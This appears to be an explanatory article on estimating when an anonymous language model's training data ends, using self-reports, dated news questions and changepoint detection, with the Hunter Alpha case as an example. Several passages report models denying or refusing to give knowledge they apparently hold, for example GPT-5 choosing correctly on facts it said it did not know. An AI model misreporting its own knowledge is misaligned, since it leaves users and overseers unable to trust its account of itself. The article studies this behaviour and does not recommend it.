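# Dating an anonymous language model's training from what it knows

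## What a model's knowledge can say about when it was trained

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict how text continues. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that then stay fixed until the developer trains the model further. Anything the model can recall without outside help therefore comes from text that existed before training ended. To date a model of unknown origin, investigators find the most recent events it can describe, or the versions of a changing document it predicts best, and infer from these how late its training text runs.

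People may need to date a model from what it knows when someone posts its weights for download without saying where they came from, or when a company offers it online under an invented name. Anonymous services became common in 2026. On 11 March OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, listed a free model called Hunter Alpha without naming its developer. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in tests for Reuters, the chatbot gave May 2025 as the end of its training data. DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same month, and speculation grew that the Chinese company was testing its next system. But the matching date had pointed to the wrong company. On 18 March, Xiaomi's model team said that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro (RTHK, 2026).

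A survey of anonymous launches by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), traces Pony Alpha to GLM-5 and Elephant Alpha to Ant Group's Ling-2.6-flash. A third model, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August, and nobody had claimed it four days later. Union Alpha's provider disclosed neither the model's architecture nor a date for its training data when it launched in September, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*.

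### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a very large body of text. Continued pretraining continues the same kind of training on a smaller or newer body of text, and developers also call it mid-training when it comes at the end of the main run. Post-training then uses example answers and feedback to turn the model into an assistant. The model before post-training is the base model, and several released models can share one. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints.

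Each stage of training uses its own text, which may come from a different period. A developer could pretrain on web pages gathered up to one spring, add news and code from the following winter, and post-train on conversations written even later. The later text does not update everything the model learned earlier. In its model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns users that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The company built the model on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it associates the January 2025 date with the whole Gemini 3 family. The most likely explanation is that the company trained an older base model on newer text, though it does not link either date to a particular stage.

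Test results can show similar layers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models about dated news events and looked for changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts to a new level. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, they found a drop at February 2023 and a much steeper one at December 2024. They suggest that the model was first pretrained on text up to early 2023 and then updated more selectively. This is a guess, since the training process is private, and a single collection of text with thin coverage of 2023 and 2024 could produce much the same scores.

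The origin of the text matters as well as the stage. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data generated by other models, possibly with some user data. Synthetic text can be new while its facts are only as recent as the training of the model that wrote it. A user's bug report, however, may be more recent than any of the web text.

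### Collection, training, release and the reported cutoff

Four dates are easy to confuse. Data collection ends when the developer takes in the last text, and each training stage has its own text, so there is one such date per stage. Training ends when the weights change for the last time. Release follows, once the developer has tested the model and prepared it for customers. The reported cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of data collection, though the public usually learns it only at release.

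A model's knowledge cutoff and its launch can be months apart. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and AWS's model card, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a launch date of 8 September. Anyone who took the launch date as the end of the training data would be off by more than four months. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has training data to June 2026 and was released on 1 September, the error would be two to three months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the day training ended on these pages, so an outsider can usually say only that it fell between the cutoff and the release.

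### What developers mean by a cutoff

Developers mean different things by "cutoff". OpenAI gives a single "knowledge cutoff" for GPT-6 Astra, exact to the day, and does not define it on the model's page. Google DeepMind gives a single month and qualifies it. Anthropic has published two dates for many of its models. The April 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and says the "training data cutoff" refers to the broader range of data used. The late-2025 edition gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on public information through July 2025 but whose knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025.

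| Claude model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 |
| Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 |

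The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which notes that the column headed "knowledge cutoff" gives the reliable cutoff. In Anthropic's lineup at the start of December 2026, that column lists June 2026 for all four current models: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. We can't use a cutoff month to distinguish between models that share it, which is one reason the Hunter Alpha match was such weak evidence.

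Even one company's pages do not always give the same cutoff for a model. In mid-2025, Anthropic described the knowledge of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as most reliable up to March 2025. By October, it listed January 2025 as the reliable date for both and March as the end of the training data. In a help page from June 2026, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 was "trained on data up until August 2025". The developer documentation lists August 2025 as that model's reliable date and January 2026 as the end of its training data. For Haiku 4.5, however, the help page gives the end of the training data. An investigator who compares a measured date with the reported cutoff of Sonnet 4.6 can therefore get results that differ by five months, depending on which page they use.

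### Reported, self-reported and effective cutoffs

Besides the developer's date, two dates come from the model itself. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. Hunter Alpha's was May 2025. The effective cutoff is the date when the knowledge the model demonstrates ends, or the date that best matches that knowledge, as measured by a specified test on a specified kind of material.

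The last part of that definition is necessary because one model can have several effective cutoffs. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs. It defines the effective cutoff separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia or a newspaper, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. The RedPajama models' training set included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models most closely matched Wikipedia as it stood in 2019. Their effective cutoff was earlier because the training set also contained older copies of the same articles from web archives, which the developers had missed when they removed duplicates.

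A model's reported cutoff, its self-reported cutoff and the date at which its scores on news questions start to fall can all differ. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 as OpenAI's reported cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights. When asked directly, the model answered September 2021. Its scores fell on questions about news from September 2023, ten months before the reported cutoff and two years after the self-reported one. For xAI's Grok-4, the reported cutoff was November 2024 and scores began to fall on news from that same month, but the self-reported cutoff was November 2023.

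### What known and unknown events show

Suppose a model can name the person whom a gunman shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. If the model has no outside source of information and did not guess, some of its training text dates from after the shooting, because nobody outside the plot could have written the answer beforehand. The training data therefore ends no earlier than that date, and knowledge of a later unpredictable event would move this limit forward. Knowing the winner of an election with one serious candidate, or the date of a scheduled festival, doesn't help, because text from the year before would have been enough. A correct answer also doesn't show which stage of training the text came from, since a few hundred post-training examples might have supplied it.

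Failure to name the victim is much weaker evidence. The model may have seen too little about the event to retain it, because stories take time to spread across the web and training data often has little from the last months before a cutoff. It may have lost the fact in later training (catastrophic forgetting). It may also know the answer but not give it. Pęzik and colleagues point out that post-training can lead a model to refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff, even when its pretraining text runs later. A confident denial should count no more than "I don't know" in dating a model, because some models deny things they have not seen. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) had models check whether academic references were genuine, and most of the models wrongly flagged too many papers published after their training cutoff.

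A correct answer about an event is stronger evidence that a model's training text covers it than a wrong answer is that the text does not. Let *a* be the chance that a model answers correctly when its training text covers the event, and *g* the chance that it guesses correctly when the text does not. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds of coverage by *a*/*g*, and a wrong answer multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *g*). If, for illustration, *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.01, one correct answer multiplies the odds by 40, while one wrong answer divides them by only 1.65. This value for *a* is not too low, since GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.72 points out of 2 on events from before its own drop, and the smallest Gemma 3 model that Pęzik and colleagues describe averaged 0.36.

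Twenty misses in a row, at the same values, would lower the odds by a factor of more than 20,000, so investigators ask many questions spread over several years and look for the point where the scores fall. But multiplying the misses together this way is valid only if they are independent, and often they are not. A model that refuses every question about events after a certain month could miss all twenty for that one reason.

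### The latest possible date

The events a model knows about give an earliest date for the end of its training text, but a latest date has to come from outside the model. If the weights are public, the day they were first posted is the latest possible date, because the file cannot contain anything learned from text written later. Anyone with a copy can check that today's file is the one posted that day by comparing cryptographic hashes, short strings that change if any part of the file changes. A modified version posted later needs its own date.

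The provider of a hosted model can replace the model behind a name without telling anyone, and sometimes does so as a matter of policy. Anthropic keeps its dated snapshots unchanged, but in late 2025 it also offered undated aliases, which it moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of release. Kim and colleagues treat their results for hosted models as describing those models only at the time of testing, since the model at a given address can change between tests. An anonymous preview has no published policy, and a provider testing an early build has good reason to replace it with a later one.

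The launch date of a service sets a latest possible end date for training text only for the model that was answering on launch day. An investigator can use the date of each recorded answer instead. A reply logged on 18 March 2026 came from a model whose training text ended by that date, whatever the provider did afterwards. For Hunter Alpha, a test that week would have set the upper end of the range of possible dates, and every unpredictable event of late 2025 that the model could describe would have brought the lower end closer to it.

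### Kinds of access and what to rule out first

An investigator with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers, so they can ask the model for its training cutoff or question it about dated events and prices. White-box access means holding the weights, which lets the investigator also read word probabilities and internal activity. They can then use the method of Cheng and colleagues, who measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, over successive versions of the same documents. This method requires the model's probabilities but not its training data. The probabilities can show which version of an article a model learned even if it gives evasive answers in conversation.

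An investigator who holds the weights can also run the model on a machine with no network connection and see every word that goes into it. Neither is possible when the model is available only through a service. Many current models can search the web while they answer, and OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports. A model that looks up last week's news will appear to have learned it, so its knowledge of an event no longer shows that it was trained after that event. Questions about the past few days work as a control, because no released model could have trained on those events. They should cover the same topics as the main test, because a service may search for only some kinds of question.

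Hidden instructions are harder to detect. Providers often place a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's message. Anthropic does this on claude.ai but, by default, not in its developer interface. If the hidden text contains today's date or a stated cutoff, the model may repeat it when asked, or refuse questions about anything later, and the investigator ends up measuring the provider's wording. One test of Ox Alpha came close to exposing such text. 李, in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*, describes how the researcher Ben Davis sent 25 different prompts and compared the number of tokens (words and word fragments) counted for Ox Alpha with the number for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 higher. That is ample room for a name and a date, but the count alone is not enough to tell what the provider put there.

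## Asking the model for its own cutoff

The quickest test is to ask the model when its training data ends. This takes one prompt and only black-box access, and the answer is usually a specific month. But a model has no record of its training. It produces the date the way it produces any other text, by predicting a likely continuation of the prompt based on its training.

### Where the answer comes from

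Pretraining text is a poor source for a model's own cutoff date. People wrote it before the model existed, so the language model cutoffs it mentions nearly always belong to older models. The developer has to supply the right date, either in post-training examples or in a system prompt. Otherwise, the model may repeat a date it learned from text by or about other models.

The best controlled evidence concerns a closely related question, what year it is now. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) tests OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. It averages the years each checkpoint gives in response to ten differently worded prompts, and calls the result the declarative current year. At the end of pretraining, the smaller model averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger one averaged 2016 with a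 standard deviation of about 4. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, both models answered 2023 to all ten prompts.

The pretraining data ended in 2023, but 2023 was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, so this result doesn't show which one determined the answer. To find out, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Across eight such shifts, the answer was always within a year of the target. The years in the post-training text therefore largely determine which year the model gives, even when that year is absurd. An investigator who gets the same date from ten wordings of the question still can't assume that it is right.

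A system prompt can change the answer without any retraining. The same team gave the smaller model a line stating the current year, testing 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. A version fine-tuned with such a line gave the exact target year in 94.6% of cases. An ordinary version did so in 50.7% and missed by an average of almost seven years. Among other developers' models, success did not rise steadily with size. Google's Gemma 3 reached 98.6% at 12 billion parameters but only 29.6% at 27 billion. The prompt changed the year the model stated much more easily than it changed what the model had absorbed in pretraining, since in a separate test based on verb tense, both OLMo versions followed the prompt in under 2% of cases.

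In these experiments, models had to give the current year, not their cutoff, and a model could handle the two questions differently. But developers supply both dates in the same ways.

### How far the answers miss

Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs and listed the answers next to the cutoffs the developers gave and the dates at which the models' scores on news questions dropped. Some of their results are below.

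| Model | Reported cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Last drop in news scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
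| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | none | July 2024 | July 2024 |

(For Grok-4, the paper's text has November 2023 and its table has October.)

Developers had reported a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Six of these gave the reported month: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and four versions of Llama. The other 17 all gave an earlier date, and the two GPT-OSS models were furthest off, at 34 months early. In a smaller test by Qian, Wang and colleagues (*LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave the reported month, but GPT-5 answered October 2024, a month later than its reported cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also records October 2023 as GPT-4o's answer.

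Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021 either because its post-training made it very cautious about what it claims to know or because it has poor information about its own training. The date may also have come from a different model. September 2021 was the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers spread widely online and probably ended up in many later training sets. OpenChat 3.5, a small model from another developer, also gave September 2021, although the last drop in its news scores came in January 2023. Copied dates would explain why nearly all the errors are too early, since older models have earlier cutoffs. But none of these studies traced a wrong answer to its source text, so this explanation remains a guess.

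A self-reported date can also change while the model's knowledge appears to stay the same. The news scores of Mistral Medium 3 and Medium 3.1 dropped in the same two months, February 2023 and July 2024, but Medium 3 gave its cutoff as December 2023 and Medium 3.1 gave November 2024. The most likely explanation is that Mistral changed the post-training or the instructions and kept the same base model.

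### The Hunter Alpha case

Hunter Alpha gave its training cutoff as May 2025, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. This match helped persuade many developers that they had found an unreleased DeepSeek model. OpenRouter's page for Hunter Alpha listed about one trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of up to one million tokens. Chinese media expected similar specifications from DeepSeek's next model, V4, and thought it could launch as early as April.

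In a test by Reuters (2026), the chatbot Hunter Alpha described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese. When asked who had made it, the chatbot replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale, and my context window length".

Observers concluded from the date, the specifications and the model's reasoning style that it was probably DeepSeek's V4. *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* (Jungco, 2026) quotes the engineer Daniel Dewhurst, who argued that reasoning style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, was less convinced, because the architecture did not fully match DeepSeek's known models.

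Hunter Alpha turned out to be Xiaomi's test build of a model meant to run AI agents. According to The Standard, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, had worked at DeepSeek, which might explain some of the resemblance in style. DeepSeek released a preview of the real V4 on 24 April (Fortune, 2026).

The inference from the date had two faults. One was that both matching dates were self-reported. Nobody had shown that Hunter Alpha or DeepSeek's model knew about events up to May 2025. The chatbot's reply about its name hints at where it might have got its date. If the name it knew was "Hunter Alpha", it could hardly have learned it from ordinary web text, because the name was an alias for the launch. Xiaomi probably supplied the name in a system prompt or late in training, and could have supplied the date in the same way. That date may still be correct, but we can't tell from the reply.

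The other fault was to treat a shared date as a sign of a shared maker. A match is evidence for DeepSeek only if a DeepSeek test build is more likely than another company's model to give the same month as DeepSeek's chatbot. The answers that Pęzik and colleagues collected give little reason to expect this. Their three DeepSeek models gave three different dates, even though the last drops in their news scores fell within about three weeks of each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered October 2023, as did Amazon's Nova Pro, Mistral's Ministral 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3. Matching models by self-reported date would therefore have grouped DeepSeek-V3.1 with models from four other companies and with neither of the other DeepSeek models. Three DeepSeek models are a small sample, but they show that the method can fail badly.

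Both faults would remain even if the May 2025 date were accurate. Companies that train models at about the same time often have similar data cutoffs.

### Instructions to pretend to an earlier cutoff

A provider can also tell a model to act as though its knowledge ended earlier than it did. Researchers study such instructions because they want to test forecasting on past events without the model using knowledge of the outcomes. An investigator needs to know how much later knowledge the model still reveals.

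Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models that their memory ended on the last day of a given year and that they had never learned anything later. They then asked questions of three types:

- **Direct facts.** Asked who the US president is, with a pretended date in 2022, the model should answer Joe Biden. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time.
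- **Word meanings.** Asked to define "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, it should describe the sound of a clock and not the video platform. This worked about 70% of the time.
- **Consequences of later events.** Asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, with a cutoff of 2018, it should answer 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. This worked only about 19.2% of the time.

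The 70% figure is weaker than it looks because Gao and colleagues counted a definition as a success if it moved any closer to the old meaning, which a random change would do about half the time. The 19.2% figure depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded on about 70% of the questions about consequences, and OpenAI's o3 on about half.

Prompt wording also affects how well a model keeps to a pretended cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the pretended cutoff in a short sentence before answering. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 64.6%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. The starting rate is much higher than the one Gao and colleagues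 found for GPT-4o, but the two are not directly comparable because Asai and colleagues filtered the questions and scored them differently.

Another test used 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. The model had to pretend that its cutoff fell in the year of each event or up to nine years earlier, and say whether the event had ever happened. With a plain instruction, it answered "no", as the pretense required, in 72% of cases. The best combination of prompts raised this to 89.5%, but about one answer in ten still showed knowledge the model was supposed to lack.

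*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models told to ignore later information still showed a 52% performance gap compared with real ignorance. Qian and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 a past date cut how often it claimed to know financial outcomes from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy.

If a hosted model has a hidden instruction of this kind, both its self-reported cutoff and its answers to direct questions may point to the pretended date. Questions about the consequences of later events can get around this. If a model's stated cutoff is 2018 but it places the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, it was almost certainly trained on text written after the postponement. One such answer is better evidence of later training than any number of statements about a cutoff. However, none of these studies tried to date an anonymous model this way, and the results for DeepSeek-R1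 suggest that models that reason before answering would reveal less.

### Uses of a self-reported date

A model's self-reported cutoff is usually no later than the date its developer reports. Pęzik and colleagues found no exceptions in their comparison, and Qian and colleagues found only one, GPT-5, whose self-reported cutoff was one month later than the developer's. If an assistant model's developer has published no cutoff, the self-reported one is therefore a rough guess at the earliest date the developer would report. It is a less reliable guide to the effective cutoff. Llama 4 Scout's self-reported cutoff matched the developer's date of August 2024, but its news scores last dropped in March of that year.

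A late cutoff date is more informative than an early one. A model could have picked up "September 2021" from years of text about older chatbots, but in early 2026 "May 2025" had far fewer possible sources. Someone may have put it in the model's training examples or instructions, probably not long before. In that case, the date would be better evidence of when the developer last worked on the model than of when its pretraining text ends. The model could also have invented the date.

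Self-reports can also help detect changes in a hosted service. An investigator can ask the same question several times a day, each time in a new conversation, to see how much the answer normally varies. If the answer then moves from one stable date to another, the provider has probably replaced the model or edited its instructions. Different answers from the provider's app and its developer interface suggest that at least one of them adds hidden text, though the two could also be running different models. With downloaded weights, the investigator can leave the system prompt empty, and if the model still gives the same date, that date comes from training.

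The investigator should choose test questions that start at the self-reported date and continue well past it, since a model can know about events years after the date it gives. Hunter Alpha's answer of May 2025 was a good reason to ask it about the summer and autumn of 2025.

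## Questions about dated news events

LLMLagBench, the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, has 1,713 questions about events spread over almost five years and uses a statistical algorithm to find the dates when a model's scores drop.

### Writing and grading the questions

Pęzik and colleagues started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected, so most of the events should have left plenty of text on the web. A language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, turned the articles into 8,415 candidate questions. The team checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as one about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because any calendar gives it, and one from April 2022 about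 the winner of the 2021 Grand National, because the answer had been public for a year.

This left about seven questions a week. All 11 source outlets are American or British, and the Independent and the Daily Mail together supplied just over half of the questions. A model that learned mostly from news in other languages could score badly in every year for that reason alone. The team plans versions based on regional news, beginning with Polish news. It keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in later training sets.

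Every model gets the same instructions to answer briefly, avoid speculation and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3-0324 then compares each answer with the correct one and gives it 0 points for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a full match. To check the grader, two people also rated a sample of 500 questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 between the grader and one person and 0.83 between the grader and the other. However, the team had adjusted the grader's settings to maximize agreement, so it might do slightly worse on new questions.

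A model can score points on questions about events it can't know about. A tennis semi-final has only two possible winners, so a guess is right half the time. The grader can also be too generous, and might give a high score to a model that says George Foreman, who died in March 2025, is still alive. To see how much this matters, Pęzik and colleagues looked at 252 questions about events after the cutoff of PLLuM, a Polish model. PLLuM got full marks on 20 and partial marks on about 27, for an average of roughly 0.27. A score above zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a model knows about a period.

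### How changepoint detection works

A single model's results are a long series of 0s, 1s and 2s, and a drop in the average can be hard to see. The team looks for drops with PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). PELT divides the scores, in date order, into stretches separated by changepoints and treats each stretch as having one constant average. Because extra stretches always improve the fit, PELT charges a penalty for each changepoint and chooses the division with the lowest total:

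total = *C*(stretch 1) + *C*(stretch 2) + … + *C*(stretch *m* + 1) + β*m*

Here *m* is the number of changepoints, β is the penalty for each one, and *C* measures how badly a single average fits the scores in a stretch. A common choice for *C* is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the stretch's average.

For example, eight scores in date order might be 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0. With no changepoint, their average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 6. With a changepoint after the fourth score, the averages are 1.75 before and 0.25 after, and the squared differences add up to 0.75 on each side, or 1.5 in total. The table shows these totals with the penalty added for three values of β.

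| Changepoints | Cost before penalty | Total, β = 0.2 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One, after score 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Two, after scores 4 and 6 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Five, after scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

With a penalty of β = 1, PELT selects the single changepoint. With a penalty of 0.2, it would select five and fit every small fluctuation, and with a penalty of 5, it would find none. Pęzik and colleagues don't give their penalty in the paper. They call the drops statistically significant, but PELT itself doesn't calculate a significance level or a margin of error for the date.

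Eight scores can be divided in 128 ways, and 1,713 scores in far too many to try. PELT instead works forward through the series and stores *F*(*t*), the lowest total for the first *t* scores. For each possible position *s* of the last changepoint, it computes *F*(*s*) + *C*(scores *s* + 1 to *t*) + β, and it stores the smallest result as *F*(*t*). It starts from *F*(0) = −β so that the first stretch adds no penalty. If *F*(*s*) + *C*(scores *s* + 1 to *t*) is already at least *F*(*t*), position *s* can never give the best result later, so PELT stops considering it.

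In the example with β = 1, *F*(5) is 1.75, with a change after the fourth score. Every earlier position comes to at least 2.2 even without the new penalty, so PELT drops them all. It still gets the same result as trying every division. According to the *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018), computing time with this pruning grows in proportion to the length of the series, given certain assumptions about the lengths of the stretches.

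We can also work out which drops PELT will miss. Suppose the average falls by *d* between a stretch of *n*₁ scores and a stretch of *n*₂ scores. Adding a changepoint between them lowers the cost by *d*² × *n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), and is worthwhile only if this gain is larger than β. In the example, the gain is 1.5² × 16/8 = 4.5, so a penalty of 5 removes the changepoint. PELT therefore needs many questions on both sides to detect a small drop.

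### What the test found in six models

The table gives the average score and refusal rate for each stretch that PELT found, except a short one between Grok-4's two changepoints. Grok-4's last average is for all of 2025.

| Model | Stretch | Average score (0–2) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | To November 2024 | 1.67 | 6.5% |
| | From January 2025 | 0.04 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | To February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
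| | To December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| | After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | To September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% |
| | After September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | To February 2023 | 1.11 | not given |
| | To May 2024 | 0.88 | not given |
| | After May 2024 | 0.13 | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | To January 2024 | 0.36 | 0.4% |
| | After January 2024 | 0.14 | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Whole period | 0.04 | 87% |

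Grok-4's results are the easiest to interpret. It answers questions well for almost four years of news events and then goes from answering well to failing over about six weeks of events, so the team puts its earliest probable cutoff in late 2024.

GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell more gradually. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, it averaged 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. PELT can represent a gradual decline only as one or more steps, and it placed a single step in September 2023. If the 2025 score reflects only guesses and grading errors, the higher 2024 score means the model knew a little about that year too. That would fit OpenAI's reported cutoff of July 2024 better than the September 2023 step does.

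Google reports an August 2024 cutoff for both sizes of Gemma 3, but the smaller model's last drop in scores came four months before the larger model's, probably because the smaller model retained less of its training data. Its drop was still detectable even though it scored badly throughout.

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, PELT found no changepoint. The model's average score was about 0.09 in 2021 and 2022 and almost zero afterwards. By the formula above, splitting the series at the end of 2022 lowers the cost by only about 3, compared with about 19 for the step in Gemma 3 4B. But someone reading the monthly scores would suspect that the model's knowledge of news stops around the start of 2023, because it earned some points in 22 of the 24 months of 2021 and 2022 and none from February 2023 to August 2025.

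### Refusals that look like ignorance

A refusal scores zero, just like a wrong answer, so a model trained to refuse questions about later events can appear to lack knowledge of them. Pęzik and colleagues therefore have the grading model recheck the answers and mark refusals and evasions. Grok-4's refusals jumped at the same point that its scores fell. They take this as a sign that the date at which it starts refusing is close to the end of its pretraining data.

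The timing can't distinguish a model that holds back what it knows from one that doesn't know and follows the prompt's instruction to write "I don't know", because both produce the same pattern.

If every refusal scores zero, dividing a model's average score by the share of questions it attempted gives its average on those attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4, this average is 1.75 both before February 2023 and between then and December 2024, so the whole drop in 2023 came from attempting fewer questions. GPT-OSS-120B's average on attempted questions, by contrast, fell from about 0.77 to 0.28. Claude's scores are consistent with it knowing less about 2023 and recognizing this, or with it becoming more cautious about recent events.

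A multiple-choice test without an "I don't know" option can reveal knowledge that a model denies having. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the right values for dated economic facts and asked in a separate prompt whether it knew them. Among the facts it said it did not know, it picked correctly for 75% of those from the period its knowledge covered. For later facts, it was right 33% of the time, not far above the 27% expected by chance. This drop in accuracy showed roughly where its knowledge ended, even though it had denied knowing many of the earlier facts. An investigator could do the same with news by offering four names for the victim of a shooting and requiring the model to choose one.

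How often models refuse also depends on the developer. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, most models refused much more often on events from 2023 to 2025. But Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, refused unusually often even on events before its reported cutoff. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of where an anonymous model's data ends, unless the high rate starts at a particular date.

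### The step in February 2023

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that when a model has two changepoints, the earlier one may mark the end of a separate training stage. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the best example in their results. Its first changepoint fell in September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI reported, but the model still averaged about 0.93 over the next seven months before a second drop. None of the other 34 models has a changepoint between its two, so hard questions are an unlikely cause. OpenAI probably added a smaller amount of newer text to an older model.

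The evidence is much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Gemma 3. Their first boundary is in February 2023, and 11 other models also have a boundary that month. All 13 boundaries fall between 12 and 26 February. The models come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. Nine companies are unlikely to have each ended a training stage in the same two weeks. Pęzik and colleagues don't discuss this cluster, so what follows is an inference from their tables.

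One possible cause is the questions. Every model answers the same 30 or so questions each month, and a few obscure ones can lower everybody's average. This clearly happened in August 2021. Grok-4 scored 1.36 that month, against 1.77 in July and 1.79 in September, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 0.79 between two months above 1.3. Many others dipped too, then recovered. March 2023 looks similar in the monthly scores on the leaderboard:

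| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | May 2023 | Changepoint in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.36 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.54 | no |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.39 | no |
| Kimi K2 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.50 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.07 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.57 | yes |
| GPT-5 | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.89 | no |
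| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.79 | no |

The February 2023 questions seem to be hard for all but the strongest models. Llama 3.3 is the only model in the table whose scores didn't recover by May, so its decline was real. If a model's scores are already falling slowly, the hard questions can lead PELT to place the boundary in February 2023, even though nothing in the training changed at that date.

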